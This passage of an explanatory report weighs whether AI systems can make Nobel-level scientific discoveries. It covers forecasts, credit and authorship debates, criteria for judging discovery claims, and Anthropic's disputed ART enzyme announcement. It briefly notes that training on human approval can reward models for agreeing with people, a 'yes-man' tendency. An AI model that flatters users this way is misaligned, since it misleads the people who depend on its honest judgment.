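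Wolf thinks AI developers are making the same kind of student. They measure progress with very hard exam questions with known answers, and they train models to be helpful and agreeable. He thinks the most important discoveries come from someone who asks whether everybody is wrong. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre against nearly everything he had read, and Einstein started from the strange assumption that the speed of light is the same for every observer. Wolf estimates that such shifts happen once or twice a year and usually lead to Nobel Prizes eventually.

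Wolf also uses CRISPR as an example. Amodei saw it as a discovery that more intelligence could have made sooner, but Wolf sees a leap that required somebody to imagine a completely different use for a familiar thing. The leap was quicker than either of them suggests. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their gene-editing work in 2012, only five years after experiments showed what CRISPR does for bacteria.

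Some of Wolf's essay has aged badly. He wrote that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. By October 2026, AI systems had supplied the core insight in many of the mathematical results that Clark listed. Chemistry provides a smaller example. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, gave ChatGPT a page and a half about his laboratory's work on crystals. According to *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026), he told an audience of scientists that most of its suggestions were obvious, but a few were things his team "would never have thought about". After three rounds of experiments, the team had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported before.

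Wolf's main claim has held up better, because he said in advance what would not count against it. He was "quite convinced" that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but he considered that excellent student work. In June 2025 he told an audience that mastering Go was impressive but inventing it would be harder (Fortune, 2025). The mathematical equivalent of inventing Go would be to connect two unrelated fields and open up a new area of research, which proving a famous conjecture does not necessarily do.

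It is also unclear how far the "yes-man" problem extends. Training on human approval can reward a model for agreeing with people. Training with a proof checker removes that incentive, because the checker accepts any valid proof, including one that contradicts what every expert believes. Wolf's argument is therefore strongest in fields where expert opinion is the only available way to judge results.

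The bigger problem with using Wolf's essay against the forecast is that his standard is higher than the Nobel committees'. AlphaFold answered a question that chemists had been asking for half a century, and its predictions could be scored for accuracy. By Wolf's criteria that is the work of a straight-A student, yet its developers received half of a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. An AI system could therefore make a Nobel-level discovery without meeting Wolf's standard.

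Yaghi is sceptical too, despite his results. He does not expect AI to matter more than people in Nobel-winning research in his lifetime, because he thinks people are more flexible and creative in chaotic situations. Walter Gilbert, who won the chemistry prize in 1980, told Grove that big discoveries happen when an experiment turns up something unexpected. He also worries that people accept the models' results as true, although some are made up or contain errors. But laureates disagree about this. Michael Levitt, who won in 2013, expects robots to do all experiments within ten years, and Craig Mello, a 2006 laureate, can imagine AI running whole research programmes.

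### One paper in a million

Scientists publish millions of papers a year, and there are three Nobel Prizes in science. If the total is roughly three million papers and each prize honours one, about one paper in a million is at Nobel level. The true share for natural science is somewhat higher, because the three million include papers in fields that have no prize, and one prize can honour several papers.

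Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites an estimate of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025. If one in a million such papers produced a Nobel-level result, that many papers a year would produce one every 12 or 13 years. But the number of papers had grown by more than a quarter in a year. If it kept growing by 25% a year, about 820,000 more would be published by the end of 2030, with an expected 0.8 Nobel-level results among them and a slightly better than even chance of at least one.

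So rarity is a weak argument against an AI-assisted discovery but a much stronger one against an AI-led discovery. If AI supplied the decisive idea in one in a hundred of those papers, the expected number of AI-led Nobel-level results by 2030 would be 0.008.

These calculations assume that every paper has the same chance of being a Nobel-level result, which is reasonable for average research but not for a project aimed at a famous problem. When Google DeepMind took on protein structure, it already knew that a solution would be extremely important, so the main uncertainty was whether its method would work. If a company chose 20 major open problems in biology and chemistry, AI had a 2% chance of solving each one in a given year, and half of the solutions were at Nobel level, the company could expect 0.2 Nobel-level results a year, or one every five years. The 2% is invented, but the two sides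 should argue about that probability, and data on average papers are little help in estimating it.

Choosing targets helps less with discoveries that nobody knew to look for, the kind Gilbert has in mind. AI's success could also raise the standard for a Nobel Prize. Yaghi thinks a new material with a magnificent property could win one when such materials were scarce, but that AI will make them common. He expects future prizes to go to people who connect a discovery to a major change in society.

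### Predictions that came true late

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, is the published version of a talk Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics found beautiful. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

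None of these predictions came true on time. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) suggested in a review that the early optimism may have arisen partly because some researchers expected to work out how people think within a few years. In *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Sullivan (1997) checked the list 39 years after its publication. The nearest match for the predicted theorem was a 1996 proof by a program at Argonne National Laboratory, which settled a question about the axioms of logic that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. Sullivan pointed out that the program proved the theorem but did not discover it.

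Later predictions were about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1992, Quaife predicted that it would one day be "fair game" for computers, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024). Lipton (2011), in *Are Mathematicians In Jeopardy?*, imagined a machine announcing a proof on 22 February 2026. He chose the date by taking the 15 years and six days between IBM computers' victories at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and adding that interval to the date of the second victory.

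| Prediction | Made in | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer becomes chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1957 | 1967 | A program proved Robbins's conjecture in 1996 |
| Riemann hypothesis is "fair game" | 1992 | No date | AI helped to prove it in November 2026 |
| Machine announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2011 | February 2026 | The proof came nine months later |

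Simon and Newell were right that computers would do these things, but their timing was off by about 30 years. Chess took roughly four times as long as they expected. The same ratio would move Rodriques's date from 2030 to the mid-2040s, although one example is hardly enough to establish a correction factor. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and two colleagues found that experts' predictions of AI timelines were generally unreliable and that experts tended to be overconfident.

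In 2024 Dean and Naibo argued that settling open questions in mathematics would remain inherently difficult for computers. They began with a result from the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the axioms. They examined three successes of automated methods and argued that each came from brute-force search, on statements that a finite search could confirm. They concluded that "current and foreseeable" results of this kind would not count against their view.

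Their examples of substantial open questions included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, both of which AI had helped to solve by the end of November 2026. The 1930s result still holds, but it limits people as much as machines, and it does not indicate how hard a particular famous problem is. The Riemann hypothesis also differs in kind from their three examples, because it is equivalent to a claim about every whole number, which no finite search could confirm case by case.

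The failure of old predictions is therefore a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it does little to show that AI will never do something. It is also weak evidence about the natural sciences. People had already stated the famous conjectures that AI helped to prove, so even the 2026 proofs fulfil only the second part of a prediction that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem.

### What would count against this view

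Another proof of a famous conjecture would do little to change these sceptics' minds, since Wolf and Kapoor and colleagues already expect AI to do well on such problems. Success in open-ended research would be more persuasive. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models. If researchers began to accept most of the papers that agents wrote on their unpublished questions, the "chasm" would be closing.

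Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that was missing from its training data, to see whether it starts to ask the right questions. The closest existing test is in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), where the best attempts achieved 15% of the gain from a training method the models had not seen. A model that matched such discoveries in several fields, without hints about where to look, would be strong evidence against Wolf's view.

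Narayanan's view would be hard to defend if a whole field began to progress faster by a measure other than the number of papers or experiments. In drug research, for example, the same number of trials might produce more treatments that work in patients.

The clearest counterexample would be a single finding in biology, chemistry or physics that leading experts considered worthy of a Nobel Prize, with complete logs showing that an AI system had proposed the decisive idea. It would be even more convincing if the experts had thought the idea was wrong before they saw the experimental results.

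## The case that AI is an instrument and people make the discoveries

Some scientists would object to the phrase "AI made a discovery" even if an AI system found the cause of Alzheimer's disease. They would call AI an instrument and credit the discovery to the people who used it, just as Robert Hooke is credited with discovering cells in 1665 when he looked at cork through a microscope. This is a claim about how to describe science, so someone can hold it and still agree with Clark that a Nobel-level result is only months away.

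James O'Donnell's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, which MIT Technology Review published in Japanese as *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), reports that AI companies now present their systems as discoverers. For example, in a biology laboratory that Anthropic announced in September 2026, Claude agents read papers and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them. Anthropic said the laboratory had already made its first discovery, a pattern near a known enzyme, though some biologists dispute its importance. Critics in the article object that new knowledge comes from people working together with an ever-growing set of tools, so calling one of those tools the discoverer is misleading.

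Two winners of the 2026 medicine prize said on 6 December that AI can unlock discoveries if researchers use it as a tool and do not rely on it entirely (AFP, *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates*, 2026). This is mainly advice about how to work, and it doesn't settle who deserves the credit when a researcher does rely on AI entirely.

Stefan Hell, who won the chemistry prize in 2014, gave Grove a reason for crediting people. He thinks a discovery includes recognising that a finding matters and showing how it will change science. Leif Erikson reputedly reached America nearly 500 years before Columbus, but the Vikings' reports changed nothing. Similarly, somebody has to know when an AI system's answer is right, confirm it in the laboratory and tell the world why it matters. The comparison is awkward for Hell because Columbus gets the credit even though he thought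 he had reached Asia and other people worked out what he had found.

The argument from shared work has a different problem: it also applies to people. Hundreds of people built and ran the IceCube detector, yet the Academy named only Francis Halzen in the 2026 physics prize. Anyone who credits Halzen but would never credit a model needs to point to another difference between them. The main candidates are understanding and responsibility, which mathematicians argued about for much of 2026.

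### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the 25, published it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

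The medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. They object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past the proxy worked well, because a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, often for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists say that companies often rush to announce AI solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite the earlier work behind them.

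In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain how a correct proof can still be disappointing. A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and reuse. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without first grasping some of the ideas that made it work. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. OpenAI's Lean proof is a logical proof, but De Toffoli and Duede are not sure that the manuscript published with it provides the understanding, so they call the result an answer but not yet a solution.

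The mathematician Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out what they need to know. They may ask for the wrong theorem and get a valid proof of it.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that the standard of understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. An AI system's proof might likewise need a whole community to interpret it. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford wants to protect people's ability to understand mathematics but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved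 for people's sake. He thinks the goal is more public knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries.

The declaration gives the instrument view only limited support. It is about what mathematics is for, and the medallists concede that ideas can come from the machine when they write of "AI-conceived ideas". Their argument also applies only partly to the Nobel sciences, where a finding can be valuable before anyone understands it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed how it works. But Vane's share of the 1982 medicine prize suggests that Nobel committees value the explanation too.

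### Who signs the paper

Responsibility is the other possible basis for crediting discoveries to people, and it has shaped the rules on authorship. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) call on mathematicians to "affirm the humanity of authorship". They say that credit and responsibility belong only to people. A mathematician who publishes a proof written by an AI system is therefore solely responsible for any errors and missing citations. The declaration grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

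Most publishers already follow a similar rule from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the committee excludes AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) extends this exclusion to agents that do research independently, and would not call them scientists either.

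AI companies have not settled on one practice:

- **OpenAI** signs as a company. Its paper on the unit distance problem, a question of Erdős's about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane, has "OpenAI" as its only author. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher there, told Computational Complexity that the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof at the end.
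- **Anthropic** names its model. It credited a system of Claude agents with its biology laboratory's first discovery, as MIT Technology Review reported. But when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he did so on his own website and said he had been working with Claude, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*.

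Both practices have drawbacks. OpenAI can correct or withdraw a paper it signs, so readers can hold it responsible, but they cannot tell from the signature whether a person or a model had the main idea. Anthropic names the model, so readers at least know that it played a part. However, Claude cannot answer for a mistake as an author is supposed to, so a reader who finds one still needs a person at Anthropic to deal with it.

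Some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration because they would credit an AI system that produced a valid proof. Michael Harris, who helped to write the declaration, replies in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that it takes a political position on the matter, and he does not claim that its authorship rule follows from the meaning of the word "author". This political defence is fair, but it means that nobody can use the rule to show that AI systems don't make discoveries, because a community can decide to put only people's names on papers whatever the machines did.

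### Credit for the decisive contribution

Critics of the instrument view reply that a microscope does not choose a hypothesis or devise a proof. They think credit should go to whoever, or whatever, made the decisive contribution.

A defender of the instrument view might answer that a person still set the goal. The 4gravitons physics blog post *AI Can’t Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (2025) accepts that this may fairly describe current AI, but doubts that it could be true of every possible system. If someone told an AI only to do "good physics" and it came up with hypotheses that this person had never considered, it would be odd to say that the person thought of them. Similarly, a professor who sets a student's topic does not usually get credit for everything the student finds.

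Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, give a fuller defence of AI as a discoverer. Some philosophers think AI cannot discover anything because it lacks real competence in a field, awareness of its own limits, or broad knowledge. Duede and Friedman answer with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967 she was a second-year doctoral student when she noticed regular "scruff" that she could not explain in the charts from a new radio telescope. She collected more data and took it to Antony Hewish, and they learned that she had found the first pulsar, a new kind of astronomical object. Hewish won a Nobel Prize for it and she did not, but almost everyone agrees that she discovered it, so a discoverer need not understand the finding at first.

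Duede and Friedman propose that a discovery either reveals a gap in knowledge, as Bell Burnell's did, or bridges a known one. Their AI example is the second kind. In the bin packing problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must fit into as few containers as possible. Researchers had a language model write short rules for choosing a container, while another program scored the rules and kept the best ones for the model to improve. After about a million rounds, the system produced a new rule that packs items tightly but avoids leaving spaces too small to use. Duede and Friedman credit the system with the discovery because its builders could not have found the rule without it.

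That reason would also credit the telescope, since Bell Burnell could not have found the pulsar without it. Duede and Friedman try to exclude ordinary instruments, such as calculators, by saying that they only speed up work people could do in principle. But this does not exclude the telescope, because nobody can see radio waves, however much time they have. A better test is what picked out the finding from the alternatives. The telescope recorded everything in its range, and Bell Burnell picked out the scruff. In bin packing, people wrote the scoring program, but the system produced the winning rule and selected it.

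### A test case

An invented example shows how far each view holds. A chemist wants to know why a promising new battery fails within weeks. Every specialist blames the liquid inside it. She gives a model her laboratory's records and asks for 200 possible causes. Number 140 is that traces of metal from the seal are setting off a reaction. She remembers that an old batch with plastic seals lasted longer, so she tests the idea. The test confirms it, and the result leads to a new class of batteries.

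On the instrument view, she made the discovery, because the model gave her 199 wrong answers along with the right one and could not distinguish the right one from the rest. The opposing view is that AI led the discovery, because she would never have thought of the seal.

Both have a point. Suppose there were a million possible causes at this level of detail. The model cut them to 200, a factor of 5,000, and the chemist cut the 200 to one, a factor of 200. These numbers are made up and ignore how hard each step was, but they show which facts would change the verdict. A random list of 200 would include the right cause only once in 5,000 tries, so the model did much more than print words. If the model had also put the seal first and pointed out the old batch itself, the chemist would only have checked its idea, and it would be hard to keep calling the model an instrument. An outsider needs to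 see the whole list and its order, because a report that "the AI suggested the seal" would be true in either case.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Guo (2026) proposes a stricter rule for judging people's work. Guo assumes that AI is a tool, and would give people no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if they did it by hand. They might still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation and taking responsibility for the result. The chemist would get credit for remembering the plastic seals, but only until ordinary models could make the same connection. This may be a sensible way to decide whom to hire, but it is a poor way to decide who discovered something, because a later model cannot change what she did.

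### Causing, answering for and being rewarded

Much of the disagreement goes away if "who made the discovery?" is split into three questions: who or what caused the finding, who is responsible for it, and who should be rewarded.

The first question is about history. The answer can be hard to establish, and it can be a machine. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has asked whether private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, helped to shape the company's Navier–Stokes proof. Nobody has shown that they did. But if a model gets its key idea from a person's unpublished work, that person is the source, and a proof checker cannot detect this. The mathematician Olga Holtz said that checking a proof in Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". The forecasts of Clark and Rodriques are also about causes, so Rodriques could be proved right in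 2030 even if no journal ever accepted an AI system as an author.

The instrument view is right that people are responsible for the results they produce with today's systems. Bjerre (2026) argues in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* that an author is the person who can answer for a work, and need not be its only source. The chemist can answer for the battery result although the idea was not hers. According to Pennock, this requires scientists who use research agents to supervise them, disclose what the agents contributed, and respond to questions about the research.

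Rewards depend on what a community wants to encourage. Prizes and jobs give people a reason to do good work and the means to continue, and there is little evidence that a model needs either. Duede and Friedman, who think AI can make discoveries, say they are not proposing models for prizes, and the Nobel rules would exclude AI systems anyway. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) think mathematicians should also reward each other less for being first. When hiring, they would rely less on lists of papers and more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, which show how well a person understands the subject.

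It is harder to decide whether credit should go to the people who use a model or the people who build it. Students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest to solve open problems with AI. Several thousand people signed a letter against it, partly because they feared that AI companies would "take credit for the effort of talented undergrads", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A Nobel committee could face the same choice over the chemist's battery. The 2024 chemistry prize offers little guidance, because Hassabis and Jumper had built AlphaFold and also used it to predict the structures.

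## How to judge a claim that AI made a discovery

A company's announcement seldom contains enough facts to establish whether an AI system caused a finding. King proposes seven criteria for judging claims of AI discovery, which are written as questions in the table. The last two rows are additions to King's list and cover problems that are easy to miss in a finished paper.

| Criterion | Question to ask | What would answer it |
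|---|---|---|
| Genuine novelty | Had anyone found this before? | A search by specialists, who also know about unpublished work |
| Causal machine contribution | Would people have found it without the system? | A record of what the system proposed, and a comparison with simpler methods |
| Documented autonomy | What did people do, and when? | Complete logs, including every prompt |
| Compelling evidence | Could something else explain the data? | Raw data and control experiments |
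| Independent verification | Has anyone with no stake in the result checked it? | A second laboratory, a blind test or a proof checker |
| Faithful communication | Does the announcement match the technical paper? | Reading the two side by side |
| Repeatability | Would the same system find it again? | Repeat runs, with the materials available to outsiders |
| Failed attempts | How many attempts failed? | The number of runs, candidates and abandoned projects |
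| Leaked answers | Could the answer have been in the training data or the prompts? | The dates and contents of the training data, and the full prompts |

Novelty, evidence and verification determine whether a result is a discovery, while machine contribution and autonomy determine whether it is AI-assisted, AI-led or autonomous. Adding up a point for each criterion would be a mistake, because a result could meet eight of the nine and still not be a discovery if it has been known for 60 years.

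People often confuse contribution with autonomy. An agent can work alone for a week and produce something that an ordinary database search would have found in a minute. In the battery example, the model did nothing unprompted, but its one suggestion may have been decisive. A reader can measure contribution by asking what people would have found without the system, using whatever simpler software they had, and autonomy by listing each time a person stepped in and what changed as a result. Choosing the database, rewording a prompt after a bad run and picking the best of 20 outputs all count as stepping in.

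Failed attempts matter most when the check is unreliable. Suppose each agent in a search has a 1% chance of reporting a pattern that looks convincing but means nothing. A single agent will probably not mislead anyone, but 950 agents would report nine or ten such patterns, and a company that announced only the best-looking one would seem to have strong evidence. But if a proof checker accepts a proof after 10,000 failures, the theorem is as true as if the first attempt had worked. The failures are useful only for judging how much the proof cost and how capable the system is.

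An AI may seem to discover an answer that it read during training, or that a person partly supplied in the prompt without noticing. The organisers of the protein competition that AlphaFold2 won prevented the first problem by using structures that were not yet public. Few announcements come with such a clean test. Outsiders can compare the date when a model's training data ends with the date when the result was first published, but this won't show whether somebody already had the idea and never published it.

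### Open problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The problems came from a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, and OpenAI executives had to delete the false claim.

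GPT-5 had still been useful, since a solution in an obscure paper can be very hard to find. The solutions were correct and anyone could check them, so the claim would have done well on evidence, verification and repeatability. But it failed on novelty, which an email to Bloom before the announcement would probably have revealed.

### Checking novelty one claim at a time

AI systems now generate thousands of research ideas, too many for specialists to check individually, so most of these systems include an automatic novelty check. Typically, the system searches for similar papers and uses a language model to judge whether any of them is too close to the idea. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, point out that such checks usually accept or reject a whole proposal, although even a very original paper is rarely new in every respect. Such a check will reject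 a good idea because one part of it is old if it is too strict, and let copies through if it is too lenient.

Their alternative, a program called ClaimNov, checks each claim separately:

1. A language model reads the proposal and lists its main claims, usually two or three. It labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result.
2. The program finds the most similar claims of the same type in earlier papers.
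3. A language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered).
4. The program converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving the closest match the most weight and each further match half the weight of the one before. Novelty is 1 minus this average.
5. A stronger language model reads the whole list of claims and matches, and decides whether the proposal is new. If it is not, the model names the earlier paper and the claims that it covers.

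For example, suppose the three closest matches to a claim are rated 5, 3 and 1, which become 1, 0.5 and 0. The weighted average is (1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.71, so the claim's novelty is about 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.

The score can overstate novelty. If one earlier paper fully covers a claim and the nine next-closest papers are unrelated, the claim still gets a novelty of about 0.5, when it should get zero because one earlier paper is enough to establish priority. The fifth step can correct this, because the final model receives the individual matches, but people should still read the list of matches rather than rely on the score.

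Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov on copies and on new ideas. To make the copies, they had a model disguise each of 95 recent machine-learning papers in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a complete restructuring that started from a different theory. They hid the original among up to 19 similar papers. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers and identified the right source for 366 of them.

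The new ideas were 400 AI-generated proposals that earlier papers had not covered but that human researchers later published, at least in part. ClaimNov wrongly rejected 1.5% of them, while the same final model without the list of claims wrongly rejected 11.8%. A third test used 100 new proposals, each with one old contribution added. ClaimNov kept 91 of them, while the best existing check kept 76.

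Even at these low error rates, many of the ideas that pass can be old if most of the proposals are old. Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are new. At the rates in the tests, about 98 of the new ones would pass, but so would about 31 of the 900 old ones. Nearly a quarter of the ideas that passed would therefore be old.

Checking a real announcement is also harder than the test. The program had to find the original among at most 20 papers, all in machine learning, whereas real searches cover millions. It reads only titles and abstracts, so it could miss a solution to an Erdős problem in the middle of a paper about something else. No program of this kind can find unpublished work, which is the main difficulty in the enzyme case below.

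### Claiming only what the evidence supports

A result can also be new but smaller than its announcement suggests. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses the term "claim drift" for when a weak claim with good evidence turns into a stronger claim without good evidence. Li proposes that every AI-assisted result should come with the strongest claim the evidence supports and the next stronger claim it does not support.

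Li divides a scientific claim into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary and a status. In the claim "this compound probably slows the growth of tumours in mice", the hypothesis is that the compound affects tumours, the strength is that it slows their growth, the boundary is mice, and the status is "probably". If the evidence is not good enough, researchers can do more experiments, claim a weaker effect, restrict the claim to fewer cases, or present it as a possibility. A company that tested the compound only on cells in a dish would have to change the boundary from mice to cells in a dish, however well the test went.

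One disputed claim comes from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new materials it tried to make. Computer calculations had predicted that the materials would be stable. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine measured how each product scattered X-rays. Other software compared the measurements with the predicted crystal structure. If the recipe had failed, the system tried another.

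Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University re-examined the results with colleagues and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. In the predicted structures, each element had its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two similar elements can share the same positions at random, and the X-ray patterns of the two arrangements can look very similar. Many of the "new" materials were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

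Li's scheme would have separated these two claims. He thinks the evidence from a self-driving laboratory usually supports the claim that the system produced its targets according to stated criteria, but does not automatically show that the products are new. At the A-Lab, even the weaker claim was in doubt because the software that judged the X-ray patterns was not reliable enough. Li's method depends on someone confirming that such checks are reliable, and here experienced crystal chemists with no part in the project did so.

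### The enzyme system that Anthropic announced

A case from September 2026 raises nearly all nine questions. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. This was the first result from the company's new biology laboratory.

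The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene whose function nobody knows, and an array (a stretch of DNA in which a unit of about 200 letters repeats at regular intervals). Anthropic calls it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Like ART, CRISPR has an array, which stores the short guides that direct CRISPR's enzymes to a particular piece of DNA. The resemblance is limited. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that ART arrays contain between 3 and 21 copies of the repeat and that none has the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR. Still, a biologist might want to know what ART does because, according to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems share its set of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

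In a single brief, Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to look for reverse transcriptase systems that nobody had described before. They chose a database that groups similar proteins into 1.9 billion clusters. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they thought agents might help because ordinary programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss anything odd that nobody thought to include. An expert looking at the DNA can notice such things but doesn't have time to look at millions of sequences.

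The agents ran on the model Claude Mythos 5. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The search took 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. The agents found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to people for review.

ART came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report.

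The search ran "without human intervention", but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", according to the technical report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

They found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In data that other researchers had already published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, up to 8% of the phage's RNA came from the array 15 minutes after infection, Constantin reports. A virus is unlikely to make that much RNA by accident, so the array probably has a purpose, but Anthropic does not know what it is. Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody has used ART to edit a gene.

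### The researcher who says he found it first

According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. His team studied them for four years but had published nothing, and said they had known about the repeats for more than a year. They regularly used Claude to write code and draft papers.

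Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no published work describing ART.

He later gave CNN a fuller account, summarised in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He called the two results "essentially the same finding". His private Claude account contained drafts of his doctoral dissertation and analyses of these systems, but he does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work on purpose and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks the search more likely relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

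Other scientists disagreed about how much Claude had achieved. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Broad Institute, read the paper for Anthropic and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said, "Many of us know about these systems." Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks AI systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

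### Scoring the enzyme claim

| Criterion | Verdict | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine novelty | New to the published literature, as far as anyone has shown | Mestre's dated files |
| Causal machine contribution | Probably substantial | A comparison with ordinary repeat-finding software |
| Documented autonomy | High during the search, low afterwards | An outside check of the prompts and logs |
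| Compelling evidence | Good for the array and its RNAs, none for a function | Tests of what the enzyme does |
| Independent verification | Partial | Peer review and experiments in another laboratory |
| Faithful communication | Mixed | A clearer account of the human-directed phase |
| Repeatability | Open | Repeat searches with the same brief |
| Failed attempts | Partly known | The fate of the other 18 reports, and of other searches |
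| Leaked answers | Open | An outside audit of the training data |

Checking the novelty of each claim separately shows where the disagreement is. The enzyme was not new, and Anthropic said in its announcement that earlier studies had identified it. Amodei also acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a somewhat similar system. Anthropic thinks Claude was the first to notice the array and the partner gene.

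If Mestre's files show the same array next to the same enzyme, he found it before Claude did, although Anthropic published first. Anthropic's statement that it knew of no published work would still be true. Shipman's remark is harder to interpret, because "these systems" could mean the enzymes alone or the whole arrangement. Until Mestre publishes his evidence, outsiders cannot compare the two findings.

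The record of the agent's session is good evidence that Claude noticed the repeats in the DNA without a person pointing them out during the search. Yoon and colleagues also traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A simpler program might have done as well, since biologists have had software for finding repeats since the 1990s, but somebody would have had to think of running it on the DNA next to the genes for these enzymes. Claude noticed something it had not been told to look for, which is more impressive than processing a large database quickly.

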